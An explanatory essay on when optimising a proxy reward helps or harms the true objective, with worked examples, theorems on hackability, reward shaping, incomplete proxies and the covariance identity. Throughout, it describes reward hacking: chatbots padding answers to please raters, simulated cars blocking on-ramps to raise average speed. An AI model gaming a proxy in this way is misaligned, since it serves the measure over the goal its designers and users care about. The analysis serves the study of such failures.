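# When a proxy reward is guaranteed to help, and when it is not

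## What is a proxy reward, and what counts as help?

A proxy reward is a measurable signal that stands in for an objective that is impossible or very expensive to measure directly. Proxies are common wherever people manage by numbers, but much of the recent theory comes from machine learning, where developers train a system by adjusting it to raise a numerical reward. This training moves the system towards whatever raises the number, whether or not the designer wanted it. The theory therefore distinguishes the true reward, R, which is the objective the designer cares about, from the proxy reward, R̃, which is the signal used in place of R or alongside it.

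Chatbots are an everyday example. A developer wants helpful answers, but the experts who could judge helpfulness are slow and expensive. So the developer pays ordinary raters, who tend to prefer longer answers even when these are less informative. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) describes length as becoming a proxy for helpfulness in this case. The chatbot is a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each answer to each question. The base policy is the starting point, which here is the chatbot before any training on ratings.

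Even a slight preference for longer answers among human raters is enough to affect a chatbot trained on their choices. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined 19,600 human comparisons between long-form answers. Raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then trained a reward model (a network that scores answers to predict which one raters will prefer) on this kind of data. Among answers to the same question, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When they trained a small chatbot to raise those scores, its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, or word pieces, and only about 2% of the gain in score remained when they compared answers of similar length.

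Still, rewarding length can be reasonable. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared AI-written legal work generated at three levels of quality. They usually preferred the better version, but it was usually also the longer one. The researchers then reversed the lengths in 300 further comparisons. Assuming that being longer helps the better answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, they estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference went with length. They decline to call this effect a bias, since careful legal work may need more words. Reward models can also err in either direction on length. On school mathematics problems, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalise them.

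Besides human ratings, developers use the verdicts of another AI model or automatic checks, such as software tests, as proxies (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*). A check on the final answer to a mathematics problem gives full marks to a lucky guess, even though it looks more objective than a rater's taste.

### From comparisons to a policy

Most preference data consist of pairwise comparisons: a rater sees two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same question x and picks one. To turn such choices into a reward, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

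P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(R(x,y₁)) / [exp(R(x,y₁)) + exp(R(x,y₂))]

The better answer is more likely to win, and its chance of winning rises with the reward gap, from about 57% at a gap of 0.3 to about 95% at a gap of 3. This chance depends only on the gap, so we cannot tell from comparisons whether every answer to a question should score one point higher. Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

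This procedure works the same way no matter who makes the choices. It estimates R from comparisons by experts and R̃ from comparisons by raters who like long answers. Zhu and colleagues point out that even infinitely many proxy comparisons would yield, at best, a perfect copy of the proxy reward.

The developer next adjusts the policy to earn a higher reward, usually with a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The penalty is a multiple β of the KL divergence, which is the average log of the ratio between the new and the old probability of an answer. For a single question, the task is to choose probabilities π(y) that add up to one and maximise

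Σ π(y)·R(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_base(y)).

The solution takes a few lines, which Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes out. Differentiate with respect to each π(y), add a multiplier η for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and set the result to zero: R(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_base(y)) − β + η = 0. Since β and η are the same for every answer, the log ratio must equal R(y)/β plus a constant, and so

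π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)·exp(R(x,y)/β).

This is the KL-regularised optimum, which later arguments rely on. It reweights the base policy, so an answer with zero probability under the base policy keeps zero probability, however high its reward. For any two other answers, the odds of the higher-reward answer against the lower are multiplied by exp(gap/β), where gap is the difference in their rewards. For a gap of 0.3, this factor is about 1.35 when β is 1 and about 20 when β is 0.1, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. A policy, together with the base policy and β, also determines a reward up to a constant for each question, so we can speak of a "true policy" and a "proxy policy" as readily as of the two rewards. In practice the developer has R̃ to put into the formula, and whether this helps depends on what we compare the result with.

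### Three uses, three baselines

Developers often optimise the proxy in place of the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is short commutes for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. When the autonomous cars were trained to maximise average speed, they blocked the highway's on-ramps. Average speed rose because traffic on the highway flowed freely, but drivers stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely.

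The baseline for this use is the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, and they call a proxy hackable if a policy that is optimal for it does so. In that case, the designer would have done better to leave the system alone. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking more loosely, as any shift towards outputs that score high on the proxy while the true reward degrades. A policy whose true reward rises well above the baseline and then loses half of that gain is hacking only under the looser definition. The stricter definition is easier to prove theorems about, because it compares the new policy with something known. It also sets a low bar when the base policy is poor, since a proxy that turns a very bad chatbot into a mediocre one counts as helping.

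In other settings, the designer has some expert labels, which are scarce judgements that reflect the true reward, and must decide whether to add a large amount of proxy data. In Zhu and colleagues' example, an experienced doctor writes a few prescriptions and students write many. Training on all of them together gives a policy close to the students', because they wrote most of the prescriptions. The baseline here is what the designer could learn from the expert labels alone. Beating the base policy would be weak evidence that the proxy data helped, since the expert labels might have done that by themselves. The goal is a lower sample complexity, the number of expert labels that suffices to learn to a given accuracy with a given confidence. If 1,000 expert labels suffice on their own and 200 suffice after training on the students' prescriptions, the proxy data have saved 800 expert labels.

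A proxy can also improve an estimate without any training. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the average true reward of an existing chatbot's answers. Experts score a few hundred answers, and an automatic judge scores a hundred thousand. If some answers have both scores (paired labels), the developer can use them to estimate how the judge tends to err and try to correct its large sample. The baseline is again the expert labels alone, this time their plain average, and the proxy helps if it gives a smaller error for the same number of expert labels.

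The same proxy can be good for one of these uses and bad for another. A judge that scores every answer exactly 0.2 too high still ranks them all correctly, so optimising its scores works as well as optimising the true reward. But the uncorrected average of its scores is 0.2 too high no matter how many answers it scores. A proxy can also track the truth closely on the chatbot's present answers and then make them much worse once it is optimised.

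### Correlation, and three answers

People usually defend a proxy by saying that it correlates with the true goal. Correlation is an average over cases, so the claim is incomplete until one says which cases. Over a distribution D of questions and answers, the correlation of proxy and true reward is

r = E_D[(R̃ − m̃)·(R − m)] / (σ̃·σ),

where m̃ and m are the averages of R̃ and R over D, and σ̃ and σ their standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues take D to be the behaviour of the base policy, and require r to be above zero before they will call a signal a proxy at all. Without some such condition, the true reward with its sign reversed would count as a proxy, and nobody would be surprised when optimising it did harm. Their choice of D fits the way people come up with proxies. Among human drivers, higher speeds do go with shorter commutes, and hardly any human driver stops for good on an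 on-ramp.

D also includes the mix of questions. If both rewards are high on easy questions and low on hard ones, r can be high even though the proxy does not distinguish good answers from bad ones to the same question. A chatbot does not choose its questions, so optimisation cannot make use of that correlation.

An appendix to Gans's paper gives an example small enough to check by hand, in which the base policy can give three answers, A, B and C, to one question. The true reward is the probability that an answer is acceptable. The proxy is 0.6 times the true reward plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, which is 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 1.0 for C. The feature could be length, for example, with C as a rare, heavily padded answer.

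| Answer | Base probability | True reward R | Proxy reward R̃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Under the base policy, the true reward averages 0.49·0.9 + 0.49·0.6 + 0.02·0.4 = 0.743, and the proxy averages 0.552. The covariance of the two rewards is 0.00967 and their standard deviations are 0.156 for R and 0.0704 for R̃, which gives a high correlation, r ≈ 0.88. But the proxy reward is highest for C, at 0.64 against 0.62 for A, so a policy that optimises the proxy without constraint will always answer C. The true reward is then 0.4, well below the base policy's 0.743, so the proxy is hackable by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues.

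The correlation was so high because the base policy rarely produces C. The proxy correctly ranks A above B, so with those two answers alone r would be exactly 1. C has a weight of 0.02 and lowers r only to 0.88; someone who drew 100 answers from the base policy would have a 13% chance of never seeing it. With the same two rewards but all three answers equally likely, r is exactly 0. If C makes up half of all answers, with A and B at a quarter each, r is about −0.19. The correlation of 0.88 therefore depends on the base policy as well as the two rewards, and optimisation replaces the base policy with another one.

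This is a small instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The law is that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target. It does not predict how soon this happens. In the example, gentle optimisation of the proxy raises the true reward before harder optimisation lowers it.

### How far a policy has moved

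Since the trouble begins when the new policy departs from the base policy, the theorems need a way to measure the departure. The KL divergence, already met as a penalty, averages the log of the probability ratio over the new policy's answers:

KL(π‖π_base) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_base(y)).

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, less one, and so punishes large ratios far more:

χ²(π‖π_base) = Σ π(y)·(π(y)/π_base(y) − 1).

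A policy that always answers A has a KL divergence of 0.71 and a χ² divergence of 1.04. For a policy that always answers C, KL is 3.9 and χ² is 49. This policy makes C fifty times as likely, but KL depends only on the logarithm of that increase. The difference matters later because a penalty based on χ² gives a lower bound on the change in true reward.

Both formulas as written deal with a single answer to a single question. A car in traffic, or an AI agent that works through a task in many steps, also affects which situations it will face next. For such cases one compares occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it visits each pair of state s and action a, as a probability distribution:

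μ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ)·E_π[Σ_t γᵗ·1{s_t = s, a_t = a}].

Here t counts the steps, the indicator 1{…} equals one when the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives later steps less weight. The factor (1 − γ) makes the occupancy measure sum to one over all state-action pairs. A policy's average reward is the sum of μ_π(s,a)·R(s,a) over all pairs. Replacing answer probabilities with occupancy measures in the KL or χ² formula gives the policy's divergence from the base policy. For a chatbot that answers once and stops, the occupancy measure is the frequency of each question times the probability of each answer to it, so comparing occupancy measures is equivalent to comparing answer probabilities.

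## Which proxies are safe however hard they are optimised?

The strongest guarantee would make it unnecessary to measure how far a policy has moved, because no amount of optimising the proxy could lower the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this idea into a definition. Write J_R(π) for the average true reward of a policy π and J_R̃(π) for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite ways:

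J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R̃(π) < J_R̃(π′).

The proxy and true rewards are unhackable if they never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Ties do not count as disagreement, so an unhackable proxy may give equal scores to policies that differ in true reward.

The definition does not depend on a base policy or a training method. Skalse and colleagues chose this because training is unpredictable. It often settles on a policy that does not maximise the proxy reward, and it sometimes jumps to a quite different kind of behaviour. Neither matters with an unhackable proxy, because any change in policy that raises the proxy reward leaves the true reward at least as high as before.

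Two kinds of proxy are obviously safe however hard they are optimised. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same reward, so it cannot misrank policies, but it also doesn't help anyone choose between them. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. It is less obvious whether any other proxies are safe.

### Why almost nothing qualifies

The proxy in the three-answer example is hackable because it ranks the padded answer C above A. Suppose C had less padding, so that its spurious feature were 0.3, the same as B's. Its proxy reward would fall from 0.64 to 0.36. The proxy rewards of A, B and C would then be 0.62, 0.48 and 0.36, in the same order as their true rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A policy that maximised this proxy would always give answer A, which has the highest true reward.

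Even so, the pair is hackable. Compare a policy that always answers B with one that answers A 43% of the time and C 57% of the time. The mixture has a true reward of 0.43·0.9 + 0.57·0.4 = 0.615, against 0.6 for B, but its proxy reward is 0.472, against 0.48 for B. A training step from the mixture to B would therefore raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. This happens because the proxy gets the relative sizes of the gaps between answers wrong. The gap between A and B and the gap between B and C are in the ratio 3 to 2 under the true reward, but 7 to 6 under the proxy. If the proxy's values for A and B stay fixed, the ratios agree and the pair is unhackable only when its value for C is about 0.387.

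The general argument relies on average reward being linear in the answer probabilities. The possible policies for the three answers form a triangle, with "always A", "always B" and "always C" at the corners. Policies with equal true reward lie on parallel lines across the triangle, and so do policies with equal proxy reward. If the two sets of lines run in different directions, a line from one set crosses a line from the other inside the triangle. These two lines divide the area around the crossing into four wedges. In one wedge, every policy has a higher true reward and a lower proxy reward than the policy at the crossing, which makes the pair of rewards hackable. Unless one of the rewards is constant, an unhackable proxy must therefore have lines parallel to the true reward's and increase in the same direction, so R̃ = a·R + b with a > 0.

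For tasks with many steps, the occupancy measure replaces the answer probabilities, since average reward is linear in it. Skalse and colleagues show that around any policy that gives every action some probability, small changes to the policy produce every small change in the occupancy measure that the environment permits. The crossing-lines argument therefore still applies. Their theorem covers any set of policies that includes some policy and all sufficiently small variations on it. On such a set, an unhackable pair of rewards must be equivalent unless one of them is trivial.

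Ignoring policies that no competent training method would produce does not avoid the problem, because the policies whose reward is within a fixed margin of the maximum also form a set of this kind, however small the margin. So do the almost deterministic policies, which in each situation choose one action with, say, at least 99% probability.

Developers often train a policy in a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what each action will lead to. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the result to this setting, proving the corresponding theorem for a correct reward combined with an imperfect simulator. Average reward is not linear in the simulator's probabilities, so the proof instead compares which small changes of policy raise the reward in the simulator and in reality. If some small change raises the reward in the simulator and lowers it in reality, the two rank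 the policies just before and just after that change in opposite ways. If no such change exists, the simulator and reality rank all policies alike.

### Choosing among a few policies

When the choice is limited to a finite list, such as a handful of finished chatbots, there are no small variations to consider, so a proxy only has to put the options in the right order, whatever the gaps between them. If the list contains only "always A", "always B" and "always C", the proxy with less padding is equivalent to the true reward because it orders the three correctly.

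Safe proxies that are neither trivial nor equivalent also become possible. Skalse and colleagues prove that they always exist by changing the true reward continuously into its negative. Some pair of policies must swap places along the way, and the two are tied just before the first swap. Stopping at that tie leaves no pair in the wrong order. For example, raising C's reward from 0.4 to 0.6 ties it with B and reverses nothing. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a small correction to the proof by requiring that the occupancy measures of the listed policies not all lie on one line, so two policies are never enough. With only "always A" and "always B", a proxy that ranks them correctly is equivalent, one that ties them is trivial, and one that ranks them wrongly is unsafe.

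The existence proof gives little practical help, since it builds the proxy out of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. If each room is truly worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that counts each room as 1 can also be safe or unsafe when their true values differ. It is safe if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the last is worth 3, because the proxy ranks the first two rooms together (truly worth 2.5) above the third. To tell which case applies, the designer needs to know the true values, which the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary.

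### Adding hints to the true reward

In tasks with many steps, a reward can be equivalent to the true one without being a rescaled copy of it. This is useful because a learner rewarded only at a distant goal may wander for a long time before reaching it, so designers like to add rewards along the way. These added rewards can backfire. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learnt to ride in a loop, collecting the reward for progress indefinitely.

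Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to the form of the added reward and described a form that avoids them, potential-based shaping. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, known as the potential. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the learner receives the true reward plus

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

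For the cyclist, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. If we ignore the discount, riding away from the goal then loses as much reward as riding the same distance towards it gains, so riding in a loop adds no net reward.

The proof that this is harmless takes one line. Add up the discounted hints along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

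Every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum after T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded, the discount shrinks γᵀΦ(s_T) to zero as T grows. The policy doesn't affect the starting state s₀, so the hints change every policy's total by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form makes a worse policy optimal in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) describes shaping as the only additive change that preserves the optimal policies whatever the environment's dynamics, and shows that this remains true when the designer has certain kinds of partial knowledge of those dynamics. A designer who wants a guarantee without knowing the environment therefore needs this form. Other additions can be harmless in a particular environment. In the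 three-answer example, a bonus for answer A would do no damage, but only someone who already knew that A was best could be sure of that.

A good potential makes learning faster. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a cart that must keep a pole upright. If the only signal is a penalty for letting the pole fall, the learner takes a while to connect the fall with the tilt that came before it. With a potential that drops as the pole tilts, it makes the connection much sooner. A badly chosen potential can slow learning but doesn't change the optimum. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts with different guesses about how much reward each action will eventually bring.

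For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, a hint based on a potential Φ gives no information about which answer is better. The task ends after one step, so the discount no longer makes the last term disappear, and the proof requires Φ to be zero at the end. The hint is then −Φ(x) for every answer to prompt x. If Φ(x) is −0.5, adding the hint raises the rewards of A, B and C from 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to 1.4, 1.1 and 0.9. The gaps are unchanged, and both the Bradley–Terry model and the KL-regularised optimum depend only on gaps. Treating each word as a step and giving potentials to half-finished answers might speed up training, but (with γ = 1) the hints for any complete answer still add up to −Φ(x). A bonus for length differs between answers to the same prompt, so the guarantee does not cover it.

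### When the proxy leaves something out

Shaping adds to a true reward that the designer already has. Most proxies instead cover only part of what the designer cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation and predicts where optimisation ends up, which can't be predicted just from knowing that a proxy misranks some pair.

In their model, the state of the world has several attributes, and the true utility U increases with each of them. The proxy increases with some attributes and ignores the rest. All the attributes compete for a shared resource. Only states s with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also increases with every attribute. Once the resource runs out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lower limit, and both utilities and C are continuous. A robot changes the world step by step, always within the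 constraint, and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

Consider a video site with two attributes, watch time w and viewer well-being q. Suppose w + q ≤ 10, neither can be negative, and U = √w + √q, so each extra unit of an attribute adds less to U than the one before. The proxy is watch time alone, and the site starts at w = 2 and q = 8.

| Watch time w | Well-being q | True utility U |
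|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Optimising watch time helps at first and then does harm. It cannot converge before the last row, because as long as q is above its lower limit, the robot can reduce q slightly and use the freed resource to raise w, which raises the proxy. This argument is the full proof of the paper's first theorem, that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

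That is not always bad, since w = 10 and q = 0 would be the best possible state if the true utility were 2w + q. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore ask when the harm is certain and unlimited. Their condition is that for every level u, the possible states with a utility of at least u form a bounded set (strictly speaking, a compact one). Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. When the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes the true utility below any given level, provided that the lower limit of an omitted attribute is low enough. When it fails, there is some incomplete proxy for which this does not happen.

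One way to satisfy the condition is for each attribute to have diminishing returns. The paper defines the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of the resource spent on it, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). The condition holds if this sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and every attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the resource per unit. These assumptions are familiar in economics, but a designer would have to justify them in each case. The paper's example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Whichever two attributes the proxy included, the true utility eventually fell below its starting level.

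The same paper proves that some changes to the set-up restore a guarantee. With one such change, the robot holds all omitted attributes constant and the proxy equals the true utility with those attributes fixed at their present values, so every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. This is safe but useless in the video example, because w cannot rise while q is fixed at 8. With more attributes, the robot can still make trade-offs among those in the proxy. It is harder to get a robot to leave alone attributes that nobody has listed.

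Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. This assumes that the robot wastes nothing, so that it reduces an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. (Without this assumption, the best worst-case plan is to switch it off immediately.) If the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest current sensitivities, small improvements in it also improve the true utility. At the start of the video example, watch time has a sensitivity of 0.35 and well-being 0.18, so watch time is the right proxy. The sensitivities become equal at w = q = 5, and the designer should stop there. This works if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the proxy. If U is concave and C is convex, the designer can reach the best possible state by combining the two remedies, putting the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy at each stage and holding everything else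 constant. But the designer must know at every stage how much each attribute matters, including those that were too difficult to measure.

### Is unhackability too much to ask?

Laidlaw and colleagues object that a proxy passes this test only if it equals the true reward up to scaling, which hardly ever happens in practice. In their view, designers choose a signal that captures the goal within a typical range of behaviour. The correlation-based definition that Laidlaw and colleagues propose requires only this.

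The three-answer example with less padding supports the objection. Its proxy is hackable in the strict sense, yet fully optimising it leads to the best answer. It is not hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because its optimum beats the base policy. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It treats both directions of disagreement alike, although behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward is usually not dangerous. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not happen to solve climate change, but missing that solution does no harm. They also stress that a hackable pair need not lead to actual hacking.

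A natural compromise is to tolerate small errors. If the proxy is within c of the true reward for every situation and action, no policy's average can be off by more than c, so the policy that is best by the proxy earns at most 2c less true reward than the best policy. In the original three-answer example, adding 0.02 to every proxy reward (which changes no ranking) reduces the largest error to 0.26. The guaranteed maximum loss is then 0.52, and the actual loss from always answering C instead of A is 0.50. This guarantee holds however hard one optimises, but c must cover every possible answer, including ones nobody has seen. Laidlaw and colleagues report that in many realistic cases the proxy is off by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

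For simulators, a similar tolerance depends on how far ahead the policy plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers rewards between 0 and 1 and a simulator whose next-state probabilities are off by at most δ (in total variation, the largest error in the probability of any event). If the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is below √(ε/δ), no policy can beat another by more than ε in total reward in the simulator and lose to it by more than ε in reality. With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, this guarantee covers only horizons below 10 steps.

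Laidlaw and colleagues are right that unhackability is a poor requirement to place on proxies. Their point about typical behaviour explains why designers choose the proxies they do, but it gives no reason to expect an optimised policy to stay within the typical range. In their traffic simulator, the optimised policy left that range by having cars block the on-ramps. A proxy that suits typical behaviour is safe only while something else keeps the policy close to that behaviour.

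## How far does a correlation carry as optimisation increases?

Training on a correlated proxy does not jump straight to the policy that maximises it. It passes through many policies on the way, and some of them may be much better than the base policy. For a chatbot, the KL-regularised optimum describes this path. Write t for 1/β, so that t = 0 is the base policy and a larger t means stronger optimisation:

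π_t(y) = π_base(y)·exp(t·R̃(y)) / Z(t),

where Z(t) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. A short calculation shows exactly how the true reward changes along the path.

### The covariance identity

Take the logarithm of π_t(y) and differentiate with respect to t. The term t·R̃(y) contributes R̃(y). The derivative of log Z(t) is Σ π_t(y)·R̃(y), which is the proxy's average under π_t, written E_t[R̃]. So

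dπ_t(y)/dt = π_t(y)·(R̃(y) − E_t[R̃]).

An answer gains probability while its proxy reward is above the current average and loses probability while it is below. Multiplying by R(y) and adding up over all answers gives

dE_t[R]/dt = E_t[R·(R̃ − E_t[R̃])] = Cov_t(R, R̃).

The true reward R changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward R̃ under the current policy. By the same formula, R̃ changes at a rate equal to its own variance, which is never negative. The proxy therefore keeps rising whether or not the true reward does, so a rising training curve is no evidence that the true reward is improving. With many questions, the true reward's rate of change is the average of the covariances within each question.

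At t = 0, the covariance has the same sign as the correlation r under the base policy. A positive r therefore guarantees that the true reward rises at first. It gives no guarantee for later steps, because each new policy has its own covariance. In the three-answer example, the correlation disappears and then reverses:

| t | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | r under π_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
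| 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.70 |
| 29 | 0.917 | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.619 | 0.862 | −0.02 |
| 60 | 0.880 | 0.000 | 0.119 | 0.622 | 0.840 | −0.95 |
| 121 | 0.685 | 0.000 | 0.315 | 0.626 | 0.743 | −1.00 |
| 200 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 | −1.00 |

The true reward peaks at about 0.862 near t = 29, where the covariance crosses zero. It falls below the base policy's 0.743 near t = 121, where reward hacking in the strict sense begins. The KL divergence from the base policy is 0.60 at the peak and 1.10 at this break-even point, less than twice as large.

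The correlation came almost entirely from the fact that the proxy scores A above B. Optimisation removes B, leaving A and C, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order. Gans separates the exponential weight into one part from the true reward and one from the spurious feature. The true reward favours A over C by 0.6·0.5 = 0.30, while the spurious feature favours C over A by 0.4·0.8 = 0.32. The difference is only 0.02, but t multiplies it, so C eventually outweighs A as t increases.

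Knowing how widely the rewards can vary extends the guarantee a little beyond the first step. The derivative of the covariance is E_t[(R − E_t[R])·(R̃ − E_t[R̃])²]. If R varies by at most W and R̃ by at most w across all possible answers, including those nobody has seen yet, this derivative is at least −W·w²/4. Integrating twice shows that the true reward stays above its starting value at least until t = 8·Cov₀/(W·w²), where Cov₀ is the covariance under the base policy. In the example, W is 0.5 and w is 0.16, so the guarantee ends at about t = 6, although harm does not begin until t = 121.

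A higher correlation does not necessarily last longer, because the correlation under the base policy depends mostly on common answers, while the point at which harm begins depends on how highly the proxy scores rare ones. Suppose C were a hundred times rarer, with a base probability of 0.0002, but had a proxy reward of 1.62, one point above A's. The correlation under the base policy would rise from 0.88 to 0.97, yet the true reward would fall below its starting value at about t = 6.5. The odds of C against A grow by a factor of exp(t·gap), where gap is C's lead over A in proxy reward. Making C a hundred times rarer therefore delays the point at which it becomes more likely than A by only log(100)/gap, which is 230 units of t for C's original lead of 0.02 and 4.6 for a lead of 1.

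### Why a less accurate proxy can teach faster

The covariance of the true and proxy rewards is their correlation r multiplied by their standard deviations, σ and σ̃. The true reward therefore rises at the rate r·σ·σ̃, with all three measured under the current policy. Even if a proxy ranks every answer correctly, the true reward can rise very slowly because the proxy's scores hardly differ between answers.

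Suppose the proxy in the example were 0.01·R. It would make no errors, but its covariance with the true reward under the base policy would be 0.00024, about a fortieth of the flawed proxy's 0.00967. Optimising the flawed proxy brings the true reward to 0.862 by t = 29, while the perfect proxy takes until about t = 650 to reach the same value. Beyond that point the perfect proxy is better, because the true reward continues to rise towards 0.9.

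Multiplying this flat proxy by 100 would solve the problem in the formula, but the starting point matters more when a neural network is trained in small steps. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) studies how long the true reward takes to rise by a given amount under policy gradient, which repeatedly adjusts the network in the direction that raises average reward fastest. It proves that if a reward model's scores have low variance over the initial policy's answers, both the proxy and the true reward rise slowly. This happens because the objective is almost flat around the starting point.

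Since this variance is not tied to accuracy, a more accurate reward model can be worse for training. The variance also depends on the chatbot being trained. In the example, the proxy's scores have a standard deviation of 0.070 under the base policy, but only 0.023 under a policy that gives A and C 49% of the time each and B 2%. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* therefore criticises benchmarks that grade reward models on accuracy alone, or without regard to the model they will train. But variance affects only how fast the true reward changes, so if the correlation is negative, a larger variance makes the true reward fall faster.

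For one common training method, the trade-off has an exact formula. In success conditioning, developers collect a policy's attempts, keep the successful ones and train the policy to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, compares filtering by true success with filtering by a proxy for it. For a single question, let R(y) be the probability that answer y truly succeeds and R̃(y) the probability that it passes the proxy's filter. By Bayes' rule, the share of y among the answers that pass is π_base(y)·R̃(y)/E[R̃]. Imitating them changes the average true reward by Cov(R, R̃)/E[R̃], while filtering by true success raises it by Var(R)/E[R]. The ratio of the two changes is

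r · (σ̃/m̃) / (σ/m),

where m and m̃ are again the averages of the two rewards. Russo proves the same ratio for every state of a task with many steps, if one measures the gain at a state as the average advantage of the new actions there. An action's advantage is how much it improves the chance of success when the base policy takes over afterwards.

In the three-answer example, one round of imitation gains 0.033 with the true filter and 0.018 with the proxy filter, a ratio of 0.53. The developer can make the proxy filter stricter by lowering every pass probability by 0.4, to 0.22 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.24 for C. The covariance and the correlation stay the same, but the average pass rate drops from 55% to 15% and the proxy filter's gain rises to 0.064, almost twice that of the true filter. The developer must then collect more than three times as many answers to get the same number of examples.

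The formula also gives a stronger guarantee than the covariance identity. For a single question, a whole round of exact success conditioning on a positively correlated proxy raises the true reward, because the filter itself limits how far the policy moves. The correlation must be measured again for the next round.

Filtering improves the policy only slightly when the filter hardly distinguishes between options. Russo gives the example of a base policy that chooses evenly between two options, which succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round of filtering raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, closing 1% of the gap to the better option.

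He also shows that too strict a filter can make the policy worse. In his example, one of 100 options has returns concentrated near its average of 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often produce very high or very low returns. The filter keeps every attempt whose return exceeds a threshold. With a moderately high threshold, the good option passes far more often than the rest, and the policy improves much more than it would with a faithful filter. With a very high threshold, the attempts that pass are mainly lucky ones from the volatile options, and the policy gets worse. The harm is slight here because the base policy averages only 0.504 and no option averages less than 0.5.

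### The angle between two rewards

In a task with many steps, a policy has much less freedom to change how often it takes one action without affecting others. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall of the true reward through the geometry of occupancy measures. In a finite environment, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies. Each reward defines a direction in which its average increases fastest.

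Karwowski and colleagues compare two rewards by discarding the parts that no change of policy can affect and measuring the angle between what remains. An angle of zero means the rewards rank all policies alike, as with the equivalent proxies of the previous section. If the angle is below 90°, optimising the proxy almost always raises the true reward at first.

Inside the solid, the path of steepest increase in the proxy reward runs straight in the proxy's direction. When it reaches a face, it continues along the surface in whichever permitted direction raises the proxy reward fastest. It turns again at each further edge, usually away from the proxy's own direction. The best direction for the true reward may lead along a different face, and the proxy's path can then lead away from that direction.

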